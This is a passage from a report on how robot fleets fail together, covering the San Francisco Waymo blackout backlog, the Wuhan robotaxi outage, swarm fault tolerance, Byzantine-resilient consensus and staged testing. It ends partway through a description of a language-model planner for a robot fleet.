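These causes call for different preparations. A power cut multiplies the robots' requests for help. If the network fails, staff can't reply to the robots, so adding more staff makes no difference. A faulty update may produce no requests, because every robot is making the same mistake without detecting it. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, 2026). If a security flaw lets an intruder pose as the control room, the intruder can give orders to the whole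 fleet, and the company may lose the use of its own commands.

### How the queue grows

Suppose that 1,000 vehicles each ask for help once every two hours, and each request takes an agent one minute. Twelve agents can answer 720 requests an hour, and 500 arrive. Then a power cut makes every vehicle ask four times an hour for 30 minutes. In that half-hour, 2,000 requests arrive and the agents answer 360, leaving 1,640 unanswered. When demand returns to normal, the agents can clear only 220 requests from the backlog an hour, so clearing it takes about seven and a half hours if no requests lapse.

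Each minute of the surge adds about 55 requests to the backlog and 15 minutes to the recovery. If the company ends the surge after ten minutes, it recovers in two and a half hours.

This calculation lets a vehicle ask again before anyone has answered its last question. If vehicles stand still while they wait, the queue grows more slowly, because a stopped vehicle asks nothing new. With *q* vehicles waiting, the number grows each hour by

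4 × (1,000 − *q*) − 720

After half an hour about 710 vehicles are waiting, and the last in line will wait about an hour. The queue clears just under two hours after the surge ends. Although this backlog is much smaller, seven in ten vehicles are standing in the road.

Keeping up with the surge would take 67 agents, about 58 of whom would have nothing to do in an ordinary hour. Calling in reserves after the surge is cheaper. In the original example, doubling the staff to 24 at that point raises the spare capacity from 220 requests an hour to 940, which cuts the recovery from seven and a half hours to an hour and three quarters.

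### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On the Saturday before Christmas, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that they can go. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also says that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and that the resulting delays added to the congestion.

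Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for robotaxi services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) gives the city's side and also covers the fire, police and emergency departments. The times below come from these two filings, except for the mayor's message, which the trade magazine Mass Transit (2026) published.

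| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cope |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo delays it by 40 minutes |
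| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew; one is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about a blocked fire engine |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives more reports of stopped cars than at any other time |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, nearly two per car. Some news reports misreported this as 1,500 stalled cars. After over 96 per cent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo points out that the total includes stops in ordinary traffic jams, so it overstates the trouble with dark signals. But the total also counts a two-minute stop the same as a forty-minute one, and the company has not published how long the stops lasted.

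A Waymo spokesperson told the broadcaster KQED, for *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), that the company's crews and tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars. Waymo knew of two more that emergency workers had moved, but the city's records show that emergency workers moved at least four.

City staff identified 42 incidents that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved blocked public transport vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. SFMTA warns that busy staff left many incidents unrecorded, and that nobody can fully separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the blackout.

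Stopped cars also trapped one another. A resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymos were crowding the junction outside his home. Fast Company's investigation of city records found six cars blocking a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocking a road at Alamo Square, according to the Ukrainian site GSMinfo (*Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*).

It is less clear how much lost phone connections contributed to the delays. In an email that LightSource reproduces, a Waymo spokesperson blamed some of the delays on the outage's effect on "local connectivity", but Waymo's later filing attributes the delays only to the number of requests. If many cars had no signal, a larger staff would have solved only part of the problem.

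Almost an hour passed between the start of the surge and the suspension. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's representatives told city legislators in March 2026 that the company had wanted to get riders to their destinations, and that the electricity company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. Waiting for a forecast to come true is an understandable mistake, but a serious one when each minute of surge adds many minutes to the recovery.

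An earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, had also served as a warning. Dispatchers made five calls and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response, and SFMTA reports that Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

Since the blackout, Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, also lists more training for hotline staff and a system for ranking operational problems by urgency. Waymo says it has improved staffing for major incidents but gave the legislators no numbers. The alert and the regional marking address the cause of this surge well, but they would help much less in an earthquake, when the roads themselves may have changed.

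### Wuhan and other outages in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese company Baidu, stopped on roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving calls at about 8:57 p.m., according to Zhang's *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (2026). They gave "system failure" as the preliminary cause and reported no injuries. A traffic officer said 100 or more cars had stopped, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. That would be about a quarter of the local fleet, which the Hong Kong outlet 星岛头条 puts at roughly 400 in *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026).

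Some cars stopped on elevated roads with fast traffic on both sides. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of other vehicles running into the back of the stopped cars. HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* describes a passenger who spent nearly two hours in a stopped car, unable to reach anyone with the emergency button. The car then drove itself to the shoulder, but he did not dare to get out until the police and a company driver arrived. Another passenger got through in seconds, and staff told him the network had failed.

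By September 2026 Baidu had not published a cause, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). A commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states, without citing an investigation, that the cars lost their link to Baidu's servers and followed a rule to stop where they were. This explanation is plausible and fits what staff told passengers, but it is unconfirmed.

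The consequences for the business are better established. Apollo Go suspended service citywide for four months and resumed in August in outlying districts, where some customers still could not get a car. According to a Bloomberg report relayed by 星岛头条, China stopped issuing new permits for autonomous vehicles and told pilot cities to check their own operations. The outage therefore also held back Apollo Go's competitors.

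In a smaller incident in San Francisco, about a dozen Waymo cars got stuck in holiday traffic on 4 July 2026, and some ran out of battery before crews and tow trucks could clear them, as Clark reports in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026). Neither a power cut nor a software fault caused the incident. An electric robot that at first needs only advice can run out of battery while it waits and then need towing.

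### Where a robot can safely wait

A minimal risk condition is the safe state that a robot should reach by itself when it cannot continue. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that this condition needs a minimum standard, because otherwise a company can count almost any standstill as safe. For four years he has pushed to add one to SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines the levels of driving automation.

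The dispute affects how a car is classified. A level 4 system must handle its own failures, whereas a level 3 system can rely on a person to take over. Bryant Walker Smith would accept level 4 for a car that keeps moving safely, or reaches a minimal risk condition, while it waits for advice. He thinks level 3 is arguably the better description if the car pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not.

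Waymo says in its filing that its cars wait for an answer to avoid entering a junction inappropriately, that answers usually come promptly, and that the cars handled the vast majority of dark signals well. The company sees no safety or reliability issue from that day that the commission needs to address in its new rules.

Both positions are reasonable for a pause of ten seconds, which looks much like a human driver hesitating, but after ten minutes Waymo's argument is far weaker. A wrong move into a junction could kill someone, but so could blocking an ambulance, and a car that takes only the first risk into account will wait too long. Waymo also told its fleet that evening to pull over and park, so some cars could evidently get out of the traffic lane, and could perhaps have done so earlier without an order.

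A time limit on waiting for help would solve much of this problem. For example, a car could request help before it reaches the stop line and wait 30 seconds, then turn onto another road or park if nobody answers. But some riders will be left at the kerb when an answer would have arrived a minute later. The car must also choose where to wait before it requests help, since it would have few good options in the middle of a junction.

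China may make something similar compulsory. According to 凤凰网, a national standard awaiting approval in June 2026 would require an automated driving system to take reasonable action by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails.

A fallback that is safe for one robot may be unsafe when a hundred use it at once. A hundred cars that stop beside the kerb on the same street can block it, even though one would be harmless. If fifty drones each plan to land at the nearest depot, they need fifty free landing places. A company should therefore check the fallback for the whole group, preferably with the network switched off.

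### Clearing a jam

Bryant Walker Smith suspects that poor handling of requests can make delays spiral beyond what a shortage of agents would cause. He is speculating about Waymo, based on what he has seen elsewhere in the industry. For example, if five cars are stopped nose to tail in one lane and agents work from the rear car forward, the first four answers free no cars and may be out of date by the time the front car moves. Working from the front would let each car move once it has its answer.

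To rank requests this way, the software needs data on which car is blocking which and where ambulances need to pass. A rider in a safely parked car near the bottom of the list might wait an hour, so the company should tell that rider to get out and walk.

One answer can sometimes serve many robots. If the 2,000 requests in the earlier example all concern the same 100 junctions, twelve agents can deal with each junction once in under nine minutes. Every car can then use the fact that a signal is dead, but each must still judge whether its own path is clear. A mistake in the shared information reaches every car at once. The information should also expire, because power returns street by street.

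Agents can also command a group of cars, for instance by closing two blocks to new arrivals and sending out the cars already there in order, starting with those nearest the exits. One order then replaces many, as when a supervisor closes a warehouse aisle, but a bad order can move the jam instead of clearing it. Agents also need an up-to-date view of the street.

Some cars will still need a person on site. If each of San Francisco's 62 retrievals took a crew one hour, ten crews would need more than six hours, and they would have to drive through the same traffic. Keeping spare crews on days without an outage is expensive. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo's representatives and the legislators at the hearing discussed paying workers from companies such as DoorDash to help with stalled cars. Those workers might be able to close a door left open, but moving a car out of a junction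 in the dark takes training and authority.

If the company has too few crews, firefighters do the work. According to SFMTA, they first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's outside speaker, and finally take control of the car if staff cannot move it remotely. They may have to do all of this before they can reach the fire.

### Keeping the surge small

The number of robots at work is the easiest thing to change before an outage. In the queue example, twelve agents can keep up with only 180 vehicles if each sends four questions an hour. A company that cannot find more agents could take most of its fleet off the road before a storm or a large public event. It would lose fares at a time of high demand and need somewhere to park the vehicles. During an outage, it can begin by refusing new trips into the affected area. San Francisco now keeps robotaxis away from some large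 events, according to GSMinfo.

Faulty updates are easier to contain, because the company chooses when they arrive. In a staged update, a few robots get the new software first. If ten vehicles run it for 24 hours, or 240 vehicle-hours, without a fault, a common statistical rule lets the company be 95 per cent confident that the true fault rate is below 3 in 240, or one fault per 80 vehicle-hours. In a fleet of 1,000, a rate just under that limit could still mean about a dozen faults an hour. Running 100 vehicles for three days without a fault would lower the limit to one fault every 2.4 hours across the fleet.

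Even a long trial may miss a fault that appears only in snow or when traffic lights are out. A long trial also delays urgent repairs, and a fix for a dangerous fault may have to reach every robot within hours. The company should keep the previous version ready in case the fix makes things worse. Releasing an update in stages limits the spread of a security flaw only if the update introduced it, because an older flaw is already in every robot. Dividing the fleet into groups with separate passwords and keys at least stops an intruder from commanding every robot through one break-in.

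### When stopping everything is dangerous

A fleet-wide stop can mean that the robots accept no new jobs, that they finish or park in a suitable place, or that they halt immediately. A control room should have a separate command for each, because choosing the wrong one can be worse than doing nothing.

Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. and tried to park its cars or return them to depots, but the city's reports peaked in the next two hours. Some people probably reported cars that had stopped earlier. But a car returning to a depot also has to cross dark junctions, where it can get stuck as easily as one carrying a passenger. Suspending the service earlier would have left fewer cars to bring back in the worst conditions. Waymo sensibly brought them back in waves, because hundreds of cars converging on one depot can cause another jam.

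An immediate halt is right when the robots are more dangerous moving than standing still, for example if an update has damaged their braking software or an intruder is steering them. Even then, some will stop on railway crossings or in tunnels, warehouse robots may block a fire exit, and drones will have to land or stay in the air. For most other faults, the robots should be able to leave such places before stopping. Intruders may target the stop command, so the company should restrict who can use it, but if two people have to approve it, both must be reachable at any hour.

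Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of stalled robotaxis could block emergency workers after an earthquake or during a fire. In a city whose residents have given up their cars, robotaxis could also stop running just when everyone needs to evacuate. Bryant Walker Smith and the legal scholar Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that cover both mass dependence on automated vehicles and the risk that they block roads.

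### Planning with the city

SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet and its service area. Companies would have to consult local agencies, disclose where and for how long their cars stop, and take part in exercises, some on the road. Waymo said in a filing two weeks before the city's that it has incident managers on duty around the clock and more than 100 specialists who can support them. Exercises would show whether those specialists can act quickly enough.

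The emergency hotline should have its own staff and phone line. During the December outage, dispatchers who needed a car moved had to wait in a queue that the outage had lengthened. From July 2026, a California law requires companies to let emergency workers reach a human operator within 30 seconds, KQED reports. But a quick answer is of limited value if the operator cannot move the car or send someone who can.

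Cities can prevent some of these calls. San Francisco already sends robotaxi companies messages about areas to avoid. At the March hearing, its fire and emergency departments asked Waymo to connect them directly to its software, but the company's representative could not commit to that. A direct connection would save minutes at every fire, but it would also let a mistaken message redirect the whole fleet, so the cars should ignore orders to leave by a closed road. Staff at both ends also need a way to cancel a message, and they should practise doing so with the ordinary phone network switched off.

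## Testing the collective and containing faulty robots

Power cuts and faulty updates can stop a whole fleet, but a collective can also fail when there is no external fault and every robot has passed its own tests. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *AERoS* that the ISO standards for industrial and service robots deal with individual robots and do not cover hazards that arise from the behaviour of a whole swarm.

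### How sound robots fail together

Two robots might share a warehouse corridor that is only one robot wide. Each has passed one test for stopping a metre short of anything in its path and another for driving on when the path is clear.

1. Robot A enters at the west end. The corridor is clear as far as its sensors reach.
2. Robot B enters at the east end, and its sensors also show a clear path.
3. They meet in the middle. Each detects an obstacle and stops.
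4. A waits for B to move, and B waits for A.
5. Robot C follows A into the corridor and stops behind it. A now cannot back out until C does.

This is a deadlock, and it will last until somebody intervenes. Both robots did exactly what their tests required.

An engineer might add a rule that a robot blocked for ten seconds backs out and tries again. With C out of the way, A and B both back out, re-enter and meet again. This oscillation is harder to spot than the deadlock because the robots keep moving. Random waiting times usually end it. Suppose each robot picks at random from four waiting times, far enough apart for the first robot to get through. They pick the same one a quarter of the time, so the chance of three failed attempts in a row is 1 in 64. Letting robots reserve the corridor prevents the meeting, but if the robot holding the reservation breaks down, the corridor stays closed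 until a person or program cancels the reservation.

Congestion also depends on factors that tests of a single robot cannot measure. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) describes tests of groups of 5, 10 and 20 robots in which up to 60 per cent had sensor or motor faults. Robots that got stuck in corridors blocked others, but robots that failed elsewhere sometimes helped by reducing traffic at the narrow points.

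A false obstacle report can spread without any robot getting stuck. If one robot mistakes glare on the wet floor of an aisle for an obstacle and tells the others, they all avoid the aisle, and none goes near enough to correct the mistake. Shared obstacle reports should therefore expire.

### When a larger swarm is less reliable

Swarms are considered robust because no single robot is essential. Winfield and Nembrini (2006), in *Safety in Numbers*, observed that researchers often made this claim but less often supported it with analysis. Some good evidence comes from *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024), in which groups of real robots continued their mission after several members had permanently shut down. Simulated swarms of 65 robots also reorganised themselves in every trial, even though the robots that failed could include the leader.

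A robot that fails only partly can do more damage than one that shuts down. Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, tested this with ten small wheeled robots that moved as a flock towards an infrared beacon. Each robot could sense whether the beacon's light reached it, but not the light's direction. Robots in the light kept slightly further from their neighbours than robots in the shade, which moved the whole flock towards the beacon. This method needed at least five robots.

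The researchers then made robots fail and timed how long the rest took to leave them behind, with ten runs of each case.

| Fault | Average time to get away |
|---|---|
| None (time to cover the same distance) | 328 seconds |
| One robot completely dead | 387 seconds |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 seconds |
| One robot with only its motors dead | 879 seconds |
| Two robots with only their motors dead | 1,279 seconds, in the six runs that succeeded |

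A robot that fails completely is just an obstacle, but one that has lost only its motors still sends the signal that holds the swarm together, so its neighbours keep turning back towards it. With two such robots, the swarm failed to reach the beacon in four runs out of ten. The times varied so much that the difference between 328 and 387 seconds may be chance, but the increase to 879 seconds is too large to be chance.

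To find out what happens in larger swarms, Bjerknes and Winfield used a standard reliability formula for a system that needs at least *k* of its *N* parts to work:

reliability = Σ C(*N*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*N* − *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *N*

C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* robots from *N*. The chance *p* that a robot is still working after time *t* is e^(−*t*/*M*), where *M* is the average time before a robot fails. They set *M* at eight hours, based on a two-year study of 13 other robots. Their swarm had always coped with one partly failed robot in ten but not with two, so they set *k* at 90 per cent of *N*.

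For *t* they used the time the swarm needs to break free of a failed robot. A larger swarm is wider and also moves more slowly, so this time grows in proportion to *N*, at 87.9 seconds per robot. These values give:

| Robots | Time to break free | Failures expected in that time | Failures the swarm can survive | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 minutes | 0.3 | 1 | 97% |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 1.2 | 2 | 89% |
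| 40 | 59 minutes | 4.6 | 4 | 51% |
| 80 | 117 minutes | 17 | 8 | Under 1% |

In a large swarm, more robots fail before the group has escaped from those that failed earlier. More reliable robots make larger swarms practical. If robots run for an average of 24 hours before failing, a swarm of 70 is about as reliable as a swarm of 20 less reliable robots.

The numbers should not be applied to other swarms, because the model treats every failure as the worst kind, and the 90 per cent rule comes from experiments with ten robots and applies to teamwork. A warehouse robot with dead motors may block an aisle, but it does not draw other robots back to it. Still, as Bjerknes and Winfield argue, one counterexample is enough to show that swarms are not automatically robust.

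A company can check its own collective with a measure from *Swarm Performance Indicators* (2023), which compares failed robots left in place with the same number taken away:

fault tolerance = % change in performance with *m* failed robots left in place − % change with *m* robots removed

If 20 robots deliver 100 boxes an hour, removing two might cut this to 92, while leaving two broken ones on the floor might cut it to 80, a further loss of 12 boxes an hour. Switching such robots off completely, including their signals, might then help more than leaving them half working. In the beacon experiment, a robot that had failed completely delayed the swarm far less than one whose motors alone had failed. However, partial failures are difficult to detect, and a drone in flight cannot simply be switched off.

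### One faulty robot and an average

A robot has a Byzantine fault when a bug, a broken part or an intruder makes it behave in a way its designers didn't intend and that may mislead the other robots. Under the strictest definition, it may also send different values to different neighbours. Byzantine faults are especially dangerous in groups that coordinate by averaging.

For example, in a group of five robots that can all communicate with one another, four work correctly and hold the values 10, 12, 14 and 16, while the fifth is stuck at 90. If each working robot repeatedly moves to the average of all five values, all four reach 28.4 after the first step, 40.7 after the second and 50.6 after the third. Each step closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 90, and after 20 steps the four robots are within 1 of it.

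LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analysed a remedy that discards extreme values before averaging. The engineers first choose *F*, the number of faulty robots they want to withstand. At each step, a robot sorts the values it receives. Of those above its own, it discards the *F* highest, or all of them if there are fewer than *F*. It does the same with the lowest values below its own, then averages what is left together with its own value. With *F* = 1, the first step is:

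| Robot's value | Discards | Averages | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 10, 12, 14, 16 | 13 |
| 12 | 10 and 90 | 12, 14, 16 | 14 |
| 14 | 10 and 90 | 12, 14, 16 | 14 |
| 16 | 10 and 90 | 12, 14, 16 | 14 |

In the next step, the first robot moves to 13.75 and the others stay at 14. All four end up at 14. The true average of the sound robots is 13, so trimming does not give the exact answer, but it guarantees that the sound robots never leave the range from 10 to 16. LeBlanc and colleagues proved that this guarantee holds on any network where no sound robot has more than *F* faulty neighbours.

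#### The links that trimming needs

Robots can stay within the range without ever agreeing. For example, eight robots might form two squads of four, one heading for 0 degrees and the other for 20. Each robot communicates with its whole squad and with two robots in the other squad. If *F* is 2, every robot discards both values from the other squad as extreme, so the squads never agree, even though no robot is faulty. The network looks well connected, since five robots would have to disappear before it could split.

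A network's ability to withstand faulty robots depends on whether individual robots receive enough information from outside their group. A network is called *r*-robust if, for any two separate groups of robots within it, at least one group contains a robot with *r* or more neighbours outside that group. *Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs* (2024) gives the usual sufficient condition for withstanding *F* faulty robots, which is that the network is (2*F* + 1)-robust. A 3-robust network is therefore sufficient for one faulty robot. The five robots in the example meet this condition because the smaller of any two groups has at most two members, each with at least three neighbours outside the group.

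LeBlanc and colleagues also found the exact condition for a network with up to *F* faulty robots in total, if each faulty robot sends the same value to all its neighbours. For any two groups with no robots in common, either every robot in one group must have at least *F* + 1 neighbours outside that group, or at least *F* + 1 robots across the two groups must each have that many neighbours outside their own group.

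Checking the robustness of a real network is laborious because twenty robots can form about 1.7 billion pairs of separate groups, and the links change as the robots move. According to *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025), the general structure of robust networks is still an open problem. Preserving robustness while a network grows is easier. A 3-robust network stays 3-robust if each new robot links to at least three robots already in it.

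Trimming has other limits. If two robots are stuck at 90 and *F* is 1, each working robot discards one 90 and keeps the other, so the group still drifts to 90. No practical choice of *F* protects against a software fault shared by half the robots. Trimming also discards the input of a robot that is the only one to be right, such as the only drone that can see a power line. It suits headings and temperature readings, but warnings of danger need a separate channel.

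### Making false reports expensive

Trimming starts afresh at every step, so it keeps no record of which robots are unreliable. *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023) describes a system in which robots pay tokens to send messages. The messages, and the program that controls the tokens, are stored on a blockchain, a shared record that every robot keeps a copy of and no single robot can alter.

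Their robots drove across a floor of black and white tiles and estimated the share of white ones (the true share was 25 per cent). Sending an estimate cost tokens. The program rejected outliers and rewarded the robots whose estimates it accepted. All robots also received a basic income of tokens at increasing intervals, so a robot that kept sending bad estimates soon could not afford to send more.

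In the main test, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points with up to 9 of 24 real robots always reporting no white tiles. In a comparison with a quarter of the robots faulty, plain averaging was wrong by more than 6.5 points. The median error stayed below 3 points in simulated swarms of up to 120 robots, a quarter of them faulty. The robots took longer to agree when more of them were faulty, because the program accepted fewer estimates.

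The method can also penalize robots that work properly. In one long simulation, two of them sent poor estimates early on, before they had seen much of the floor, and earned far fewer tokens than the others for the rest of the run. Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that a cleverer faulty robot could get round their simple program. They also chose a task that one robot could do alone and fixed the number of robots in advance, whereas in an open swarm an intruder might pretend to be many robots at once. Zhao, Pacheco and colleagues (2023) have since proposed a more general version that engineers can adapt to different missions.

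Like trimming, the token system relies on most robots being right. If glare makes three-quarters of the robots misread the floor, the program will reject the correct reports from the rest.

### A sequence of tests

A test needs a standard to test against. AERoS is a six-stage process for showing that a swarm is safe enough to deploy, from listing hazards to trying out the finished system. Abeywickrama and colleagues illustrate it with robots that store and fetch coats at public events. Their example requirements apply to the swarm as a whole:

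- Fewer than 10 per cent of all the robots in the swarm may be stationary outside the delivery area at any time. A robot counts as stationary if it has not moved for over 10 seconds.
- Every robot outside the delivery area must move at least every 100 seconds.
- The number of stationary robots may rise by less than 10 per cent if half the robots have motor faults, or if a tenth lose all communication.
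- Fewer than five robots may ask a trained person for help at once.

Catching one problem takes several such rules. If 2 robots out of 40 are deadlocked in a corridor, only 5 per cent are stationary, so the group passes the first rule, but the second rule catches them after 100 seconds.

Some of the published example rules are impractical to test. One allows fewer than one hard collision a day in normal operation, and another allows such collisions to rise by less than 0.1 per cent when a tenth of the robots cannot communicate. Even if there were normally one collision a day, a 0.1 per cent rise would mean only one extra collision in 1,000 days. A company should check that it could detect a breach of each rule in the time it has for testing.

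#### Simulation

Simulations can be repeated hundreds of times and can include faults that would wreck real robots. The OFFSET team, whose field exercise put one commander in charge of about a hundred robots, used simulation to study how drones got in one another's way at take-off. Simple geometry had already shown that the launch area could hold only 206 of the planned 240 vehicles at safe distances from one another.

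Brown and Adams (2023), in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, simulated 60 drones surveying 12 buildings. They varied the spacing between drones and the number of takeoff waves, and ran each combination 20 times. A drone counted as blocked when it could not find a clear route. It hovered and kept trying, which used up its battery.

Launching the drones in two waves instead of one reduced congestion, but four or six waves sometimes made it worse, even with 90 seconds between them. The best number of waves changed when the team chose different buildings. Packing the drones in a honeycomb pattern saved space but increased congestion.

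The number of blocks was a misleading measure. The tightest spacing often produced the fewest blocks but the longest total time blocked, because drones stuck at the launch area never got far enough to be blocked elsewhere. A team that looked only at the count might have chosen the worst layout.

Brown and Adams then compared 20 simulations with a real shift on 16 November 2021, which began with 81 drones in the launch area. The real shift had 31 new blocks in the first minute, and the simulations averaged 38. The timing of blocks matched well, with a correlation of 0.82. The correlation for how long they lasted was 0.996, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because short blocks dominated both sets. The simulation also predicted crowding at one building where none occurred. It included no enemy, whereas in the exercise the building's defences had disabled the real drones before they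 could block each other.

A simulator shows only problems that follow from what its designers put in. The 2018 survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* notes that simulations and field tests cover only particular cases. A mathematical proof can cover every case of a simplified model, but a proof for 20 robots may not hold for 19 or 21. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024), which builds on AERoS, criticises earlier mathematical models for not using data from simulations. If a proof, a simulation and a trial disagree, at least one of them rests on a wrong assumption.

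#### Real and virtual robots together

Adding virtual robots to a few real ones lets a company test the supervisor, the screens and the software that assigns tasks with more robots than it can yet afford. However, the test may reveal nothing about crowding. In OFFSET, the virtual drones did not cause congestion for the real ones or experience any themselves. A mixed group of 100 drones, 70 of them real, therefore tests whether the commander can manage 100, but it tests crowding among at most 70. Engineers can make the test more realistic by having real robots treat virtual ones as obstacles, though this will not reproduce radio interference or the wind from another drone's rotors.

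#### Small groups of real robots

Small trials with real robots expose problems that simulators tend to understate, such as slipping wheels, weak batteries and poor position data. OFFSET's satellite positioning could be wrong by 5 metres, many times the width of a drone. Testers should also cause faults on purpose, including partial ones. For example, they can disconnect a robot's motors but leave its radio on, or make it repeat one sensor reading.

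But a group can be too small to show anything useful. A group of four of Bjerknes and Winfield's robots would not have reached the beacon, and a group of ten showed little sign of the problems their model predicts for forty.

#### Staged growth

The company can then enlarge the group in steps, such as from 10 robots to 20 and then 40, and repeat the fault tests each time. Before each step, the team should record the simulator's predictions for output, total time blocked and recovery after a fault. If the real group does much worse than predicted, the team needs to find out why before adding robots. Growing in steps can reveal the size at which extra robots start to reduce total output, but it may miss a fault that is rare or that appears only at the next size up.

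#### Monitoring in operation

Customers, weather and worn parts will eventually produce a situation that nobody tested. Software should keep checking the same requirements in daily use, and AERoS also calls for a record of the expected differences between tests and real operation.

Monitoring software can isolate a suspect robot by stopping it, cancelling its reservations and telling its neighbours to ignore its messages. False alarms limit how freely the software should do this. If robots develop one real fault per 1,000 hours of work, and the monitor wrongly flags a healthy robot in 1 per cent of hours, about 10 of every 11 robots it isolates will be healthy. A second check, such as asking the robot to make a small test movement, can avoid many of these errors. A person should also have to approve isolating more than a few robots in an hour, because a sudden wave of suspects may mean the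 monitor is wrong.

### What to log

One robot's log rarely explains a group failure. In the corridor, A's log shows only that an obstacle stopped it, and so does B's. Investigators need to put the logs together, which works only if the company has planned for it. The following records would cover most failures:

- **Time and place:** each robot's position and speed, and the error of its clock. If two clocks may differ by two seconds, logs that put A in the corridor one second before B cannot prove which entered first.
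- **Waiting:** when and where each block started and ended, and which robot or reservation was in the way. If A was waiting for B and B for A, the deadlock is obvious.
- **Messages:** what each robot sent and received, with running numbers that reveal losses. The data files that Strobel and colleagues published include each estimate a robot sent and how many pieces of the blockchain it obtained when it met another robot.
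- **Beliefs:** what the robot took to be true, where the information came from and which values it discarded.
- **Software:** the version and settings in use at the time.
- **Commands:** who or what gave each order, to which robots, and whether they carried it out.
- **Work by hand:** battery changes, repairs, and robots that someone picked up and moved. OFFSET's staff changed batteries again late in the November shift, but nobody recorded exactly when.
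- **Ownership:** which organisation controls each robot. In OFFSET's last shifts, two teams flew at the same time and shared their vehicles' data. Nobody had announced this beforehand, so the logs did not clearly separate the two swarms, and Brown and Adams left those shifts out of their analysis.

Robots can be lost along with their logs, so they should send copies of the most important entries elsewhere. A blockchain does this automatically, so investigators can recover the shared record from any surviving robot and prove which robot sent each message. In a ten-hour simulation with 120 robots, the record came to only 73.6 megabytes because it contained mostly numbers. The record proves what a robot reported but not that the report was true, so investigators still need the raw sensor data from around the time of the failure. Each robot can keep the last few minutes of this data in a loop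 and save them whenever it or a neighbour stops unexpectedly.

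## Letting an AI system do the supervising

A large fleet produces more logs, alerts and camera images than the people in its control room can read. Amazon describes operations managers watching dozens of dashboards while responding to breakdowns and reallocating resources. More capable robots don't necessarily solve this. In the lunar field test with five robots, Oberacker and colleagues recorded an autonomy ratio of 86 per cent, but the single operator still had a workload of 78.2 per cent.

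Some companies and researchers are therefore trying out AI supervisors, programs that do part of a human supervisor's job. Many recent designs use a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, because it accepts instructions in ordinary language and can respond to events that nobody listed in advance.

An AI supervisor that settles 80 per cent of requests may reduce the number of human supervisors by less than 80 per cent, because it will probably settle the easy ones. Suppose a company's 200 robots send 180 requests an hour and the average request takes a person 2 minutes. That is 360 minutes of work an hour, enough for six supervisors. If the 144 requests the AI settles would have taken a person 1 minute each, and the other 36 take 6 minutes each, people still have 216 minutes of work an hour, and the company needs four supervisors.

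### From an instruction to moving robots

Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control*, describe a language-model planner for 20 simulated wheeled robots. An instruction such as "Move cargo from Security to Admin" goes through seven steps:

1. The operator types the instruction into a chat window.
2. The language model divides it into subtasks, here a pickup at Security and a delivery to Admin.
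3. The model assigns the subtasks to robots.
4. The model writes the plan in a fixed format. It has only four actions to choose from (move robots to given places, assemble a formation, break one up, do nothing), which it can arrange in sequence or in parallel.
5. Separate software checks the plan, and corrects or rejects parts of it.
6. A conventional central planner finds the routes, and the robots drive them.
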